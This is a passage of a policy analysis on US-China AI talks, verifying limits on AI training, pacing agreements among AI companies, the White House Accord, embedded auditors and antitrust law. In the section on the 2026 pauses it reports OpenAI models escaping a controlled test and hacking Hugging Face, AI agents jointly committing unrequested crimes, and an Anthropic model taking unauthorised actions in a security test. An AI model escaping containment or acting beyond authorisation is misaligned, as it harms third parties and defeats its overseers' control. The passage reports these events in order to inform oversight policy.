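Americans who favour dialogue disagree about where it should lead. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that experts from both governments regularly explain to each other how they test models and reduce dangers. Each country would adopt whatever it found useful, without bargaining or waiting for the other. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Their example is the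 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each side affirmed a policy it wanted anyway.

This suits measures that help a country even if it acts alone, such as securing its own models against theft, but not a pause or a low cap on training compute, which each government would accept only if the other did too. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone such limits until the exchanges have built some trust. They also report that others want more now. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would like an agreement that puts some constraints on China's AI and modest ones on America's. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines and set up a way to manage crises.

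*AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a US think tank that favours limited government, accepts talks but warns against signing anything. It cites Japan, which announced in 1934 that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, after the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around its limits. It also cites the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme. R Street thinks AI is even harder to check, because nothing about a model can be measured as simply as a battleship's tonnage.

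Both examples concern limits on weapons, and the second involves a treaty without inspectors, so they give little reason not to sign a confidence-building measure. R Street itself praises the Cold War hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up through a signed memorandum. A government also cannot secretly break a promise to answer a telephone, because the caller knows at once. The naval case is also weaker than it looks, because Japan had to give two years' notice before it could leave.

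The Trump administration's position is close to R Street's. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but wrote in September that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two countries can keep talking despite this disagreement, as long as neither tries to settle it in the talks.

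Some critics think China would use talks to delay. Kimmel takes the worry seriously and adds that either government might want to talk without acting, to look responsible or to hold off binding rules. How much this matters depends on what a government gives up while it talks. If Washington keeps its export controls and goes on testing its own models, it loses little from a year of empty meetings and might even learn something. Former officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses, presumably one reason for Chinese officials to be careful about what they disclose.

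Delay is a much bigger problem for anyone who thinks a limit is urgent, because companies keep training stronger models while diplomats discuss definitions. One safeguard against delay is to give the talks small tasks with deadlines. If the two governments failed to name contacts for the incident channel and hold a first drill within, say, six months, there would be reason to doubt that they were ready for anything harder.

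## Checking compliance with limits on AI

A government that promised not to train AI models above a certain size could break the promise for months before anyone outside noticed. A mediator might help the two sides agree on the size, but someone would have to check compliance to make the promise credible.

### What inspectors could check

Limits on physical things, such as the chips needed for a large training run, are the easiest to check. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found that most would regulate models according to training compute, partly for this reason.

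A limit on what a model can do is harder to check, because inspectors would need a reliable test. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors measure physical things such as radiation, and that nobody has a comparable way to measure whether an AI system will cause harm. Existing tests are more informative when a model fails them. A model that can't answer hard questions about biology probably couldn't help a novice make a weapon, but one that can answer them might not be much help either.

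A promise to delete a model is almost impossible to verify. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model is a file, so even a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Barnett concludes that governments would do much better to prevent a dangerous model from being trained than to try to control it afterwards.

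### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Governments could start counting chips with methods they already have. They would make chipmakers report every sale, trace older chips through customer records and require owners to declare their data centres. Inspectors would then visit the sites to check the declarations. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) cites an estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

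The missing 1.5 per cent could still matter. In a country with 10 million advanced chips, it would be 150,000 chips, more than Barnett's figure for training a frontier model. As Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

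Neither government would have to rely only on the other's declarations. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database, uses satellite images and permits to estimate the size and power of large sites, and in November 2026 Epoch published a study of a Huawei data centre at Horinger in China. These estimates are rough, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that a site's cooling capacity, one clue to its computing power, could be half or twice the estimate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images alongside other methods.

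Other tools still need research. Engineers could give each chip an identity that an international registry would track, or build in a way to confirm its location. Scholefield and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown these methods to be practical, and that governments might have to replace or refit chips already in use. Military data centres are more of a political problem. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let anyone count the chips in sensitive ones.

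### Confirming what a computation was

A chip count shows how much a country could compute, but the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an existing one. The crudest way to rule out training is to switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. This needs no new technology and reveals few secrets, but the owner loses all income from the chips, and Barnett considers it a last resort.

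In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit outlined a way to check chips that stay in use. During a computation, the equipment regularly records a "fingerprint" of the data, a short code that does not reveal the data but would change if anyone altered it. The owner keeps the data and declares what the computation was. Inspectors later choose a few moments at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats those parts of the computation to check whether the results match the declaration and the fingerprints.

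Inspectors can check a lot of activity by repeating a small random sample of it. Suppose an owner falsely reports 3 per cent of the hours in a year. If inspectors repeated the work from 100 hours chosen at random, just over 1 per cent of the year, they would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one falsely reported hour.

Nobody has yet run such a system between rival states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from an Oxford research group, estimates that governments could check compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special-purpose devices and build a data centre that both sides had verified. Astral Codex Ten puts the time at one to two years, though its author contributed to Plan A and has recommended grants for groups developing the technology.

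According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, devices that monitor traffic between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. Monitoring the much heavier traffic between chips inside the data centre is harder, and operators would probably have to introduce it in phases.

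Engineers also need to know which rule to check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* explains that some tools can verify only one kind of claim, such as that the model running on a set of chips is the one that passed certain tests. Amodo, which builds such tools, wants governments and companies to tell it which claims matter most. But negotiators may hesitate to choose a rule until they know it can be checked. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which would let diplomats and engineers work together on choosing rules and finding ways to check them.

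### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

Limits on compute would weaken over time unless governments also restricted research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP four years from now would produce a model that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. Barnett cites estimates as high as a sixtyfold improvement a year, at which the same gain would take about 13 months.

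Restrictions on research are hard to check with satellites or chip counts, because much of the work needs only modest equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, and several of them are old. Inspectors could interview researchers, as the chemical weapons treaty lets them interview staff at plants. They could also work permanently inside AI companies, as American inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Some AI companies already give outside evaluators regular access. Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families. The US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

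Suppose a secret project employs 200 people, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 63 per cent. Scher thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so interviewing many of them would be feasible. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, and if a project needed only 20 people, each as likely to report it as before, the chance would fall to 10 per cent.

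Each government would also use its own intelligence agencies. Nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other with satellites and other sensors, and forbade each to interfere with the other's monitoring. An AI agreement could include the same clause immediately. Other methods on Scher's list are not ready, and some may never be. For instance, scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable.

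### Three designs

The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, would stop the development of more powerful general models. Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty would allow such development unless auditors found unacceptable risks. Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a US research group, would let development continue slowly under joint limits and then pause it.

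| | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval and monitoring from 10²² | Audits above a compute threshold still to be chosen | A ceiling on ability that both countries raise together |
| Who checks | Inspectors at monitored sites, and each side's intelligence agencies | A network of national AI safety institutes | Auditors from each country in the other's data centres |
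| Length of any halt | Possibly decades | Until the risks are acceptable | 2035 to 2040 |

MIRI's proposed limit on training, 10²⁴ FLOP, is low even by the standards of models already released. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically uses about 40 per cent of that capacity, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit.

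Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the monitored chips. The agreement would also restrict research, and its members could not only impose sanctions but also disrupt a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead, could leak secrets and lacks political support. They propose to reach it in stages, starting with confidence-building measures.

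The conditional treaty would require less. Its auditors would examine models, security against theft and how developers manage risk, and the institutes could pause development. Scholefield and colleagues do not set a threshold; the proposals they found range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

This treaty would probably be easier to sign than MIRI's but harder to verify, because tests of models would largely determine whether development continued. The most revealing tests require access to a model's inner workings, and a government might allow only its own institute to run them. The United States would then have to accept a Chinese institute's findings on Chinese models, and vice versa.

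Plan A is a scenario that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, move nearly all their chips to sites that the other country can audit, and open their AI research to outsiders. They pause when models reach the level of top human experts. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as a "verified slowdown" that would stretch perhaps a year of development over a decade.

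Plan A also tries to ensure that a country would gain nothing by cheating. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with project leader Daniel Kokotajlo, each country might hold switches that could destroy the other's new chips if the deal collapsed. Rodriguez and Cox, who prepared the interview, report that monitoring equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. They also report the project's view that a secret programme on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. That view is less plausible during a five-year pause, when the open programmes would not be advancing.

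*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how the two countries could cripple each other's data centres but not how they would settle a disagreement about what is safe. In one scene, the two presidents argue over a new training method until Xi agrees to a joint ban. The Plan A side replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited better ideas.

The chemical weapons and test ban treaties both have councils whose voting rules settle disputed inspections, but a vote between two countries can end in a tie. The United States and China would need to agree in advance on what happens when they disagree. They could decide, for example, that a disputed method stays forbidden until both approve it.

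### When inspection reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that inspection is the main obstacle to arms control. A state needs to see enough to be sure that its rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it to attack. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they cannot reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with one.

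After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors looking for forbidden weapons in Iraq had to get close to the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those organisations. The inspectors worked for an international body, but one government still exploited their access.

Limits on AI look hard to verify. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is especially difficult when a technology is widespread in both the economy and the armed forces and its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones. An inspector in an AI data centre might learn an army's plans, as well as trade secrets like those the US government wanted to protect when it rejected inspections of biological sites in 2001.

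Citizens could lose privacy too. The critic of Plan A points out that if people come to rely on AI for most of their work, a government able to read what passes through the data centres could read almost everything. The plan would let some customers use AI without companies storing their requests, but only within fixed limits. According to the reply, the plan would still work if a much larger share of use were private.

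### Devices that answer only yes or no

Nuclear inspectors have sometimes managed to learn one fact without learning others. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads.

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) started the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons was not going into new ones. A full radiation reading would have revealed secrets of warhead design, so engineers put the detector behind an "information barrier", equipment that analysed the reading but kept it hidden. The system checked whether a sealed container held plutonium, whether it was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount,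 and showed inspectors only green or red lights.

The host must be sure that such a device does not leak secrets, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged the lights. Britain and Norway began working on this problem together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so Britain could not show it how one is built. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles. Norwegians pretended to dismantle a warhead, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, and British officials acted as inspectors. The two countries also designed a simple detector together so that both would understand how it worked.

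Inspectors can also choose at random which copies of a device to use and which to take apart. If the host had tampered with two of ten copies, inspectors who took five apart would have a 78 per cent chance of opening at least one of the two.

The Trilateral Initiative had completed much of the technical work and drafted a model agreement by the time it ended in 2002, but the United States and Russia did not put either into practice.

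An equivalent device for AI could check, for example, whether a data centre's declared computation matches a sample that inspectors rerun in a sealed facility. The inspectors would learn only "match" or "no match". Scher similarly suggests having an AI model read a company's code and report only signs of forbidden research. Both sides would have to trust that the model was competent, that nobody had tampered with it and that it had access to all the relevant code.

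An AI chip is also far more complicated than a radiation detector, so taking one apart proves less. And negotiators would have to settle the question in advance, because although one yes-or-no answer about the size of a training run reveals little, ten answers, with the threshold moved each time, could narrow the size to about a thousandth of the possible range.

A working device would make possible some agreements that states would reject if they had to admit ordinary inspectors. In the invented bet at the start, signing was worth 4.5 to a state before subtracting *S*, the damage from exposed secrets. The state would refuse to sign if inspectors with full access would cause damage of 6, but it would accept a yes-or-no device that would cause damage of 1, because signing would then be worth 3.5.

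### How long a pause could hold

Finding a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, studied how that time changes during a pause between a leading country and a follower. Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips but stop improving their models. A country that starts cheating later has more computing power, so there is less time to respond even though the gap between the two countries' models stays the same.

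In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind, and ideas from the leader account for about four-fifths of its progress. Those ideas help less as it catches up, so it would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Compute doubles every six months, so the follower could catch up in 8.6 months if it started one year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it started after two years.

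Gan then asks whether both countries would choose to comply. A mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each of them, a race is worth 1, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. A cheat that the other side discovers in time ends up in the race and gets 1. If the chance of timely discovery is *q*, cheating is worth

3.2(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 3.2 − 2.2*q*,

which falls to 2.5 when *q* is about 32 per cent.

When the window is 12 months, inspectors can provide that chance even if they take an average of 31 months to discover a violation. When it is 5.7 months, they have to discover violations in an average of 15 months. Faster discovery costs more, and neither country will pay more than 1.5, its gain from pausing instead of racing. At the price Gan assumes, spending 1.5 reduces the average discovery time to 18 months, which deters cheating only while the window is at least 6.9 months long. The window shrinks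 to 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries carry out the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
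| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and needs none of its ideas | Never holds |

Joint safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable. In the example, it cuts the chance of a catastrophe during a mutual pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent. The calculation stops at month 31.8 because after that too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up. This does not mean that the agreement collapses at that point.

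The exact months mean little, because Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring without evidence. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments from the AI Futures Project. Gan also keeps the leader's own opportunity to cheat fixed at 12 months. If that opportunity shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

The assumed danger of a race matters even more. In the basic example, a race has a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan uses the 80 per cent risk from the underlying scenario, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not believable. With a 28 per cent risk, the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately.

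Deterrence in the model is also weaker than most governments would want. A country that cheated at the start would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that to 10 per cent would require inspectors who took about five months on average to discover a violation. Those inspectors would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times its gain from the pause. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and Coe and Vaynman's problem of exposed secrets, both of which would make agreement harder. Even when cooperation is possible in the model, both countries will still race if each expects the other to.

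The shrinking window is a more reliable result than any of the dates, because it follows from the growth of compute during the pause. If the two countries also stopped adding chips, and research did not speed up for other reasons, the window would stay the same length. Plan A's joint control of the chip supply would let them stop adding chips, but chipmakers would lose much of their sales.

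## Agreements among AI companies

AI companies would lose money in a slowdown, and a company that slowed down alone would lose the most. Its customers and investors could move to a rival with a better model, and researchers who want to build the strongest systems could leave. Felstead (2026) adds in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each company may think it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

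### A race that neither company wants

Suppose two equally advanced companies, A and B, can each slow down or race. The invented numbers below are what each outcome is worth per month, first to A and then to B.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B slows down, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does B. As a result, both race and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both slowed down.

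A promise to slow down does not change this if nobody can check it. But if the companies agreed to slow down for ten months and evaluators would expose a breach after two, the other company would then start racing too. A cheat would get 8 for two months and 3 for the other eight, an average of 4, which is less than the 6 it would get by keeping its word. The honest company would average 2.4, only a little less than the 3 it would get by racing from the start. With these numbers, A should slow down if it sees at least a 23 per cent chance that B will do the same. If the evaluators needed more than six months to find the breach, a company would again do better by cheating.

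A third company, C, works in another country and is not part of the agreement. If C is far behind, it might take business worth 1 a month from each of A and B while they slow down, leaving them 5 each. If C is close behind, it might take 4 from each, leaving them 2, and they would rather race and get 3 each. C might also build the dangerous model that A and B were trying to avoid, and evaluators inside A and B could not stop it.

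US Treasury Secretary Bessent made this argument on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning US think tank, points out that Bessent was assuming China would not cooperate, so Chinese cooperation might change the American position.

### The pauses of summer 2026

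In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. It stopped reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. By 21 August it had resumed some smaller training runs, but Virtualization Review (2026) quoted the company as saying that its largest planned run "remains on hold".

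Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Nolan (2026). Anthropic had resumed most of the training under new safeguards by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

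OpenAI and Anthropic each paused in response to their own incidents, without a formal agreement. A leading company can evidently stop some of its work for a few weeks without losing its competitive position. But both companies had to repair their test systems anyway, and a pause of a few weeks sets a company back far less than a year-long one would. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that either company would accept a long slowdown.

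More than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter that asked the US government to support international efforts to "pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The letter did not include a method for doing this. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

By late June, Anthropic had already said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause would need rules on what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. No other company took up the offer that summer.

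### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that in the attack on Hugging Face a group of AI agents had worked together on crimes nobody had asked them to commit. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet.

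Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

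Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of that time. He now believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could take this time without losing the American lead. The second claim is doubtful unless China slows down too. In Gan's example of a pause, a follower six months behind needed only a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped. A leader that only slowed down would stay ahead for longer, but perhaps not for two years.

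Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, backed Amodei the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). So did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Agreeing in public required little of them, so their replies were weak evidence of what their companies would do.

Critics questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and doubted that the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown tends to preserve the companies' current ranking, so it may be easier for the leader to accept than for a company that hopes to overtake it. But the leader's self-interest does not make its proposal wrong, and could make its promise to slow down easier to believe.

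The companies faced conflicting pressures from investors and staff. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Days before Amodei's essay, an Anthropic employee had resigned and accused industry leaders of "gambling with our lives". A company that slows down may therefore lose some researchers but keep others who would have left.

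### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks the companies promised.

Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to enter other systems. An internal team and then an external auditor would check that this monitoring worked, and an independent committee of the company's board would oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but they did not promise to slow down.

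The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, since the companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

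These commitments are voluntary, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it acknowledges that laws might follow. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

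The accord may still be useful. A company that misses a public deadline will embarrass itself and the president and give its critics a reason to demand a law. From January 2028, Illinois law will also require some developers to have their frontier models independently audited.

### Who could check the companies

Anthropic carried out the first step of Amodei's plan in October by giving employee-like access to six people from METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

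| Who checks | Access | Right to publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | Whatever companies offer or the law requires | The government decides | Taxpayers |
| External auditors under the accord | Agreed with each company | Agreed with each company | The company |
| METR at Anthropic | Much like an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | METR has in the past refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations |
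| Four assessors at OpenAI | An agreed scope for each | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Unclear |

The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. Examiners work for a regulator that can punish a bank, and they usually keep their findings confidential. METR can publish what it finds but cannot fine Anthropic or order it to stop training. Its influence depends on how customers, investors and officials react to its reports.

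The US government has that power and has used it. In 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, it used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. It also persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. But it has kept its framework for these decisions secret, so rival companies cannot tell whether officials are treating them all alike.

The accuracy of an audit can depend on who pays the auditor. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, some factories kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Others were randomly assigned an auditor paid from a central fund, and a second team rechecked some of the readings. The randomly assigned auditors were much less likely to report a polluting factory as clean, and those factories then cut their pollution. AI companies could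 similarly pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors, although far fewer people can audit a frontier model than a factory's pollution.

Because METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, it could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping a promise. But it would also see both companies' secrets, and each would want to be sure that its own did not reach the other. A similar concern applies to Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in 2025.

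### Checking a promise and mediating one

It would be awkward for the evaluators who check whether companies are keeping their promises to also mediate the negotiations over what to promise. Suppose evaluators learned from internal documents that a company could survive a six-month slowdown, although it had told its rivals it could survive only three months. If the evaluators used this to press for six months, the company would have good reason to show them less in future. Evaluators who had brokered an agreement might also be slow to report that it was failing.

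Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme that would give a checker more power. Evaluators would test models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models, until someone found a way to reduce the danger. In one version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, and so would be closer to an arbitrator than to a mediator.

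Someone would still have to help the companies agree on the tests and on what counts as a similar model. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the US government to mediate their discussions "or at least enable" them.

The administration's task force could do this, since it already meets the companies. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day work period. It also commissioned a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). But it has published no proposal for a slowdown.

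### When slowing down together is illegal

American competition law makes such discussions risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output regardless of its purpose. A joint pause could look like one, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

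A company that pauses alone runs little legal risk because it has agreed to nothing. Felstead considers a formal pact between competitors the riskiest design and separate contracts with a common auditor easier to defend. Even with separate contracts, though, one company's failed test would restrict another company's products. Clear commitments, notices, checks and penalties make a pause work better, but a plaintiff could use each of them to prove that the companies had an agreement.

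Safety might not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 an association of American engineers told the Supreme Court that it should be free to ban competitive bidding because bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument, saying that Congress had already chosen competition. Felstead accepts that judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who are not party to any sale, but a company's lawyers could not count on this.

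On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs say that the chief executives' public replies to Amodei formed much of the agreement, and that subscribers will get less for their money. They do not object to a company independently deciding to slow down.

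The plaintiffs will have to show more than similar behaviour, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that parallel conduct alone does not establish an agreement. Publicly praising a rival's essay is also much weaker evidence than signing a contract. Even so, the damages could be large. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a slowdown made the service worth 5 per cent less. The loss would be $600 million a year, which American law would triple to $1.8 billion.

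### What the government could change

Companies may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition, because American courts protect such petitions. But they cannot assume that an official's presence makes a private agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol, and held that officials' tacit approval would not have protected them. The White House Accord's meetings on safety standards carry less risk than talks about a slowdown, mainly because the companies are not discussing how much to produce.

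The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for enforcing antitrust law, could publish guidance on which safety agreements they would tolerate. The agencies have opened an inquiry into rules for cooperation between competitors. Guidance would reassure companies about federal lawsuits, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger protection against competition claims. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, under official supervision, and gives participants a legal defence if such claims are brought. The US government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. An agreement to develop AI more slowly would be an unusual use of this law, and opponents would probably challenge it.

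AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, a request the administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, had already doubted the companies' sincerity in September (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). His view carries more weight because he also helps lead the AI task force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

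The suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption could let the leading companies divide up the market under the pretext of safety. Felstead supports safety cooperation but opposes a general exemption, and thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to pass a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified danger thresholds. Companies would not be conspiring by obeying such a law, and it would also bind newcomers and companies that had refused to sign any agreement.

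A law could also change the payoffs in the table. If a company were fined 4 a month for racing, it would get 4 instead of 8 when the other slowed down, and would lose 1 instead of gaining 3 when both raced. Slowing down would then be the better choice for both A and B, whatever the other did.

The fine would not apply to C, the foreign company. American CFC makers had a similar worry in the 1980s, that US rules would not bind their foreign competitors. The US government could restrict C's sales in America, but only C's own government could make C slow down everywhere else.

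## Who could mediate on AI, and what they could draft

An agreement that covers both American and Chinese companies has to come from talks between the two governments. A third party might help, but neither government appears to have publicly accepted or refused any particular mediator.

A mediator would have to be acceptable to Washington and Beijing, understand the technology and keep secrets. It would also need to offer something the two governments lack, even if only a proposal that neither wants to make itself. The table gives rough judgments of five candidates.

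| Candidate | Acceptable to both? | Technical skill | Secrecy | What it could offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Probably, for a narrow task | Good for its size | Good | A venue and experienced drafters |
| Switzerland | Probably, as a host | Strong universities | Good | A venue and practice in carrying messages |
| A group of middle powers | Doubtful in Beijing | Strong, especially in Britain | Weaker with each member | Markets and chipmaking equipment |
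| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Beijing yes, Washington no | Strong on the panel | Poor, because their work is public | Support from other states |
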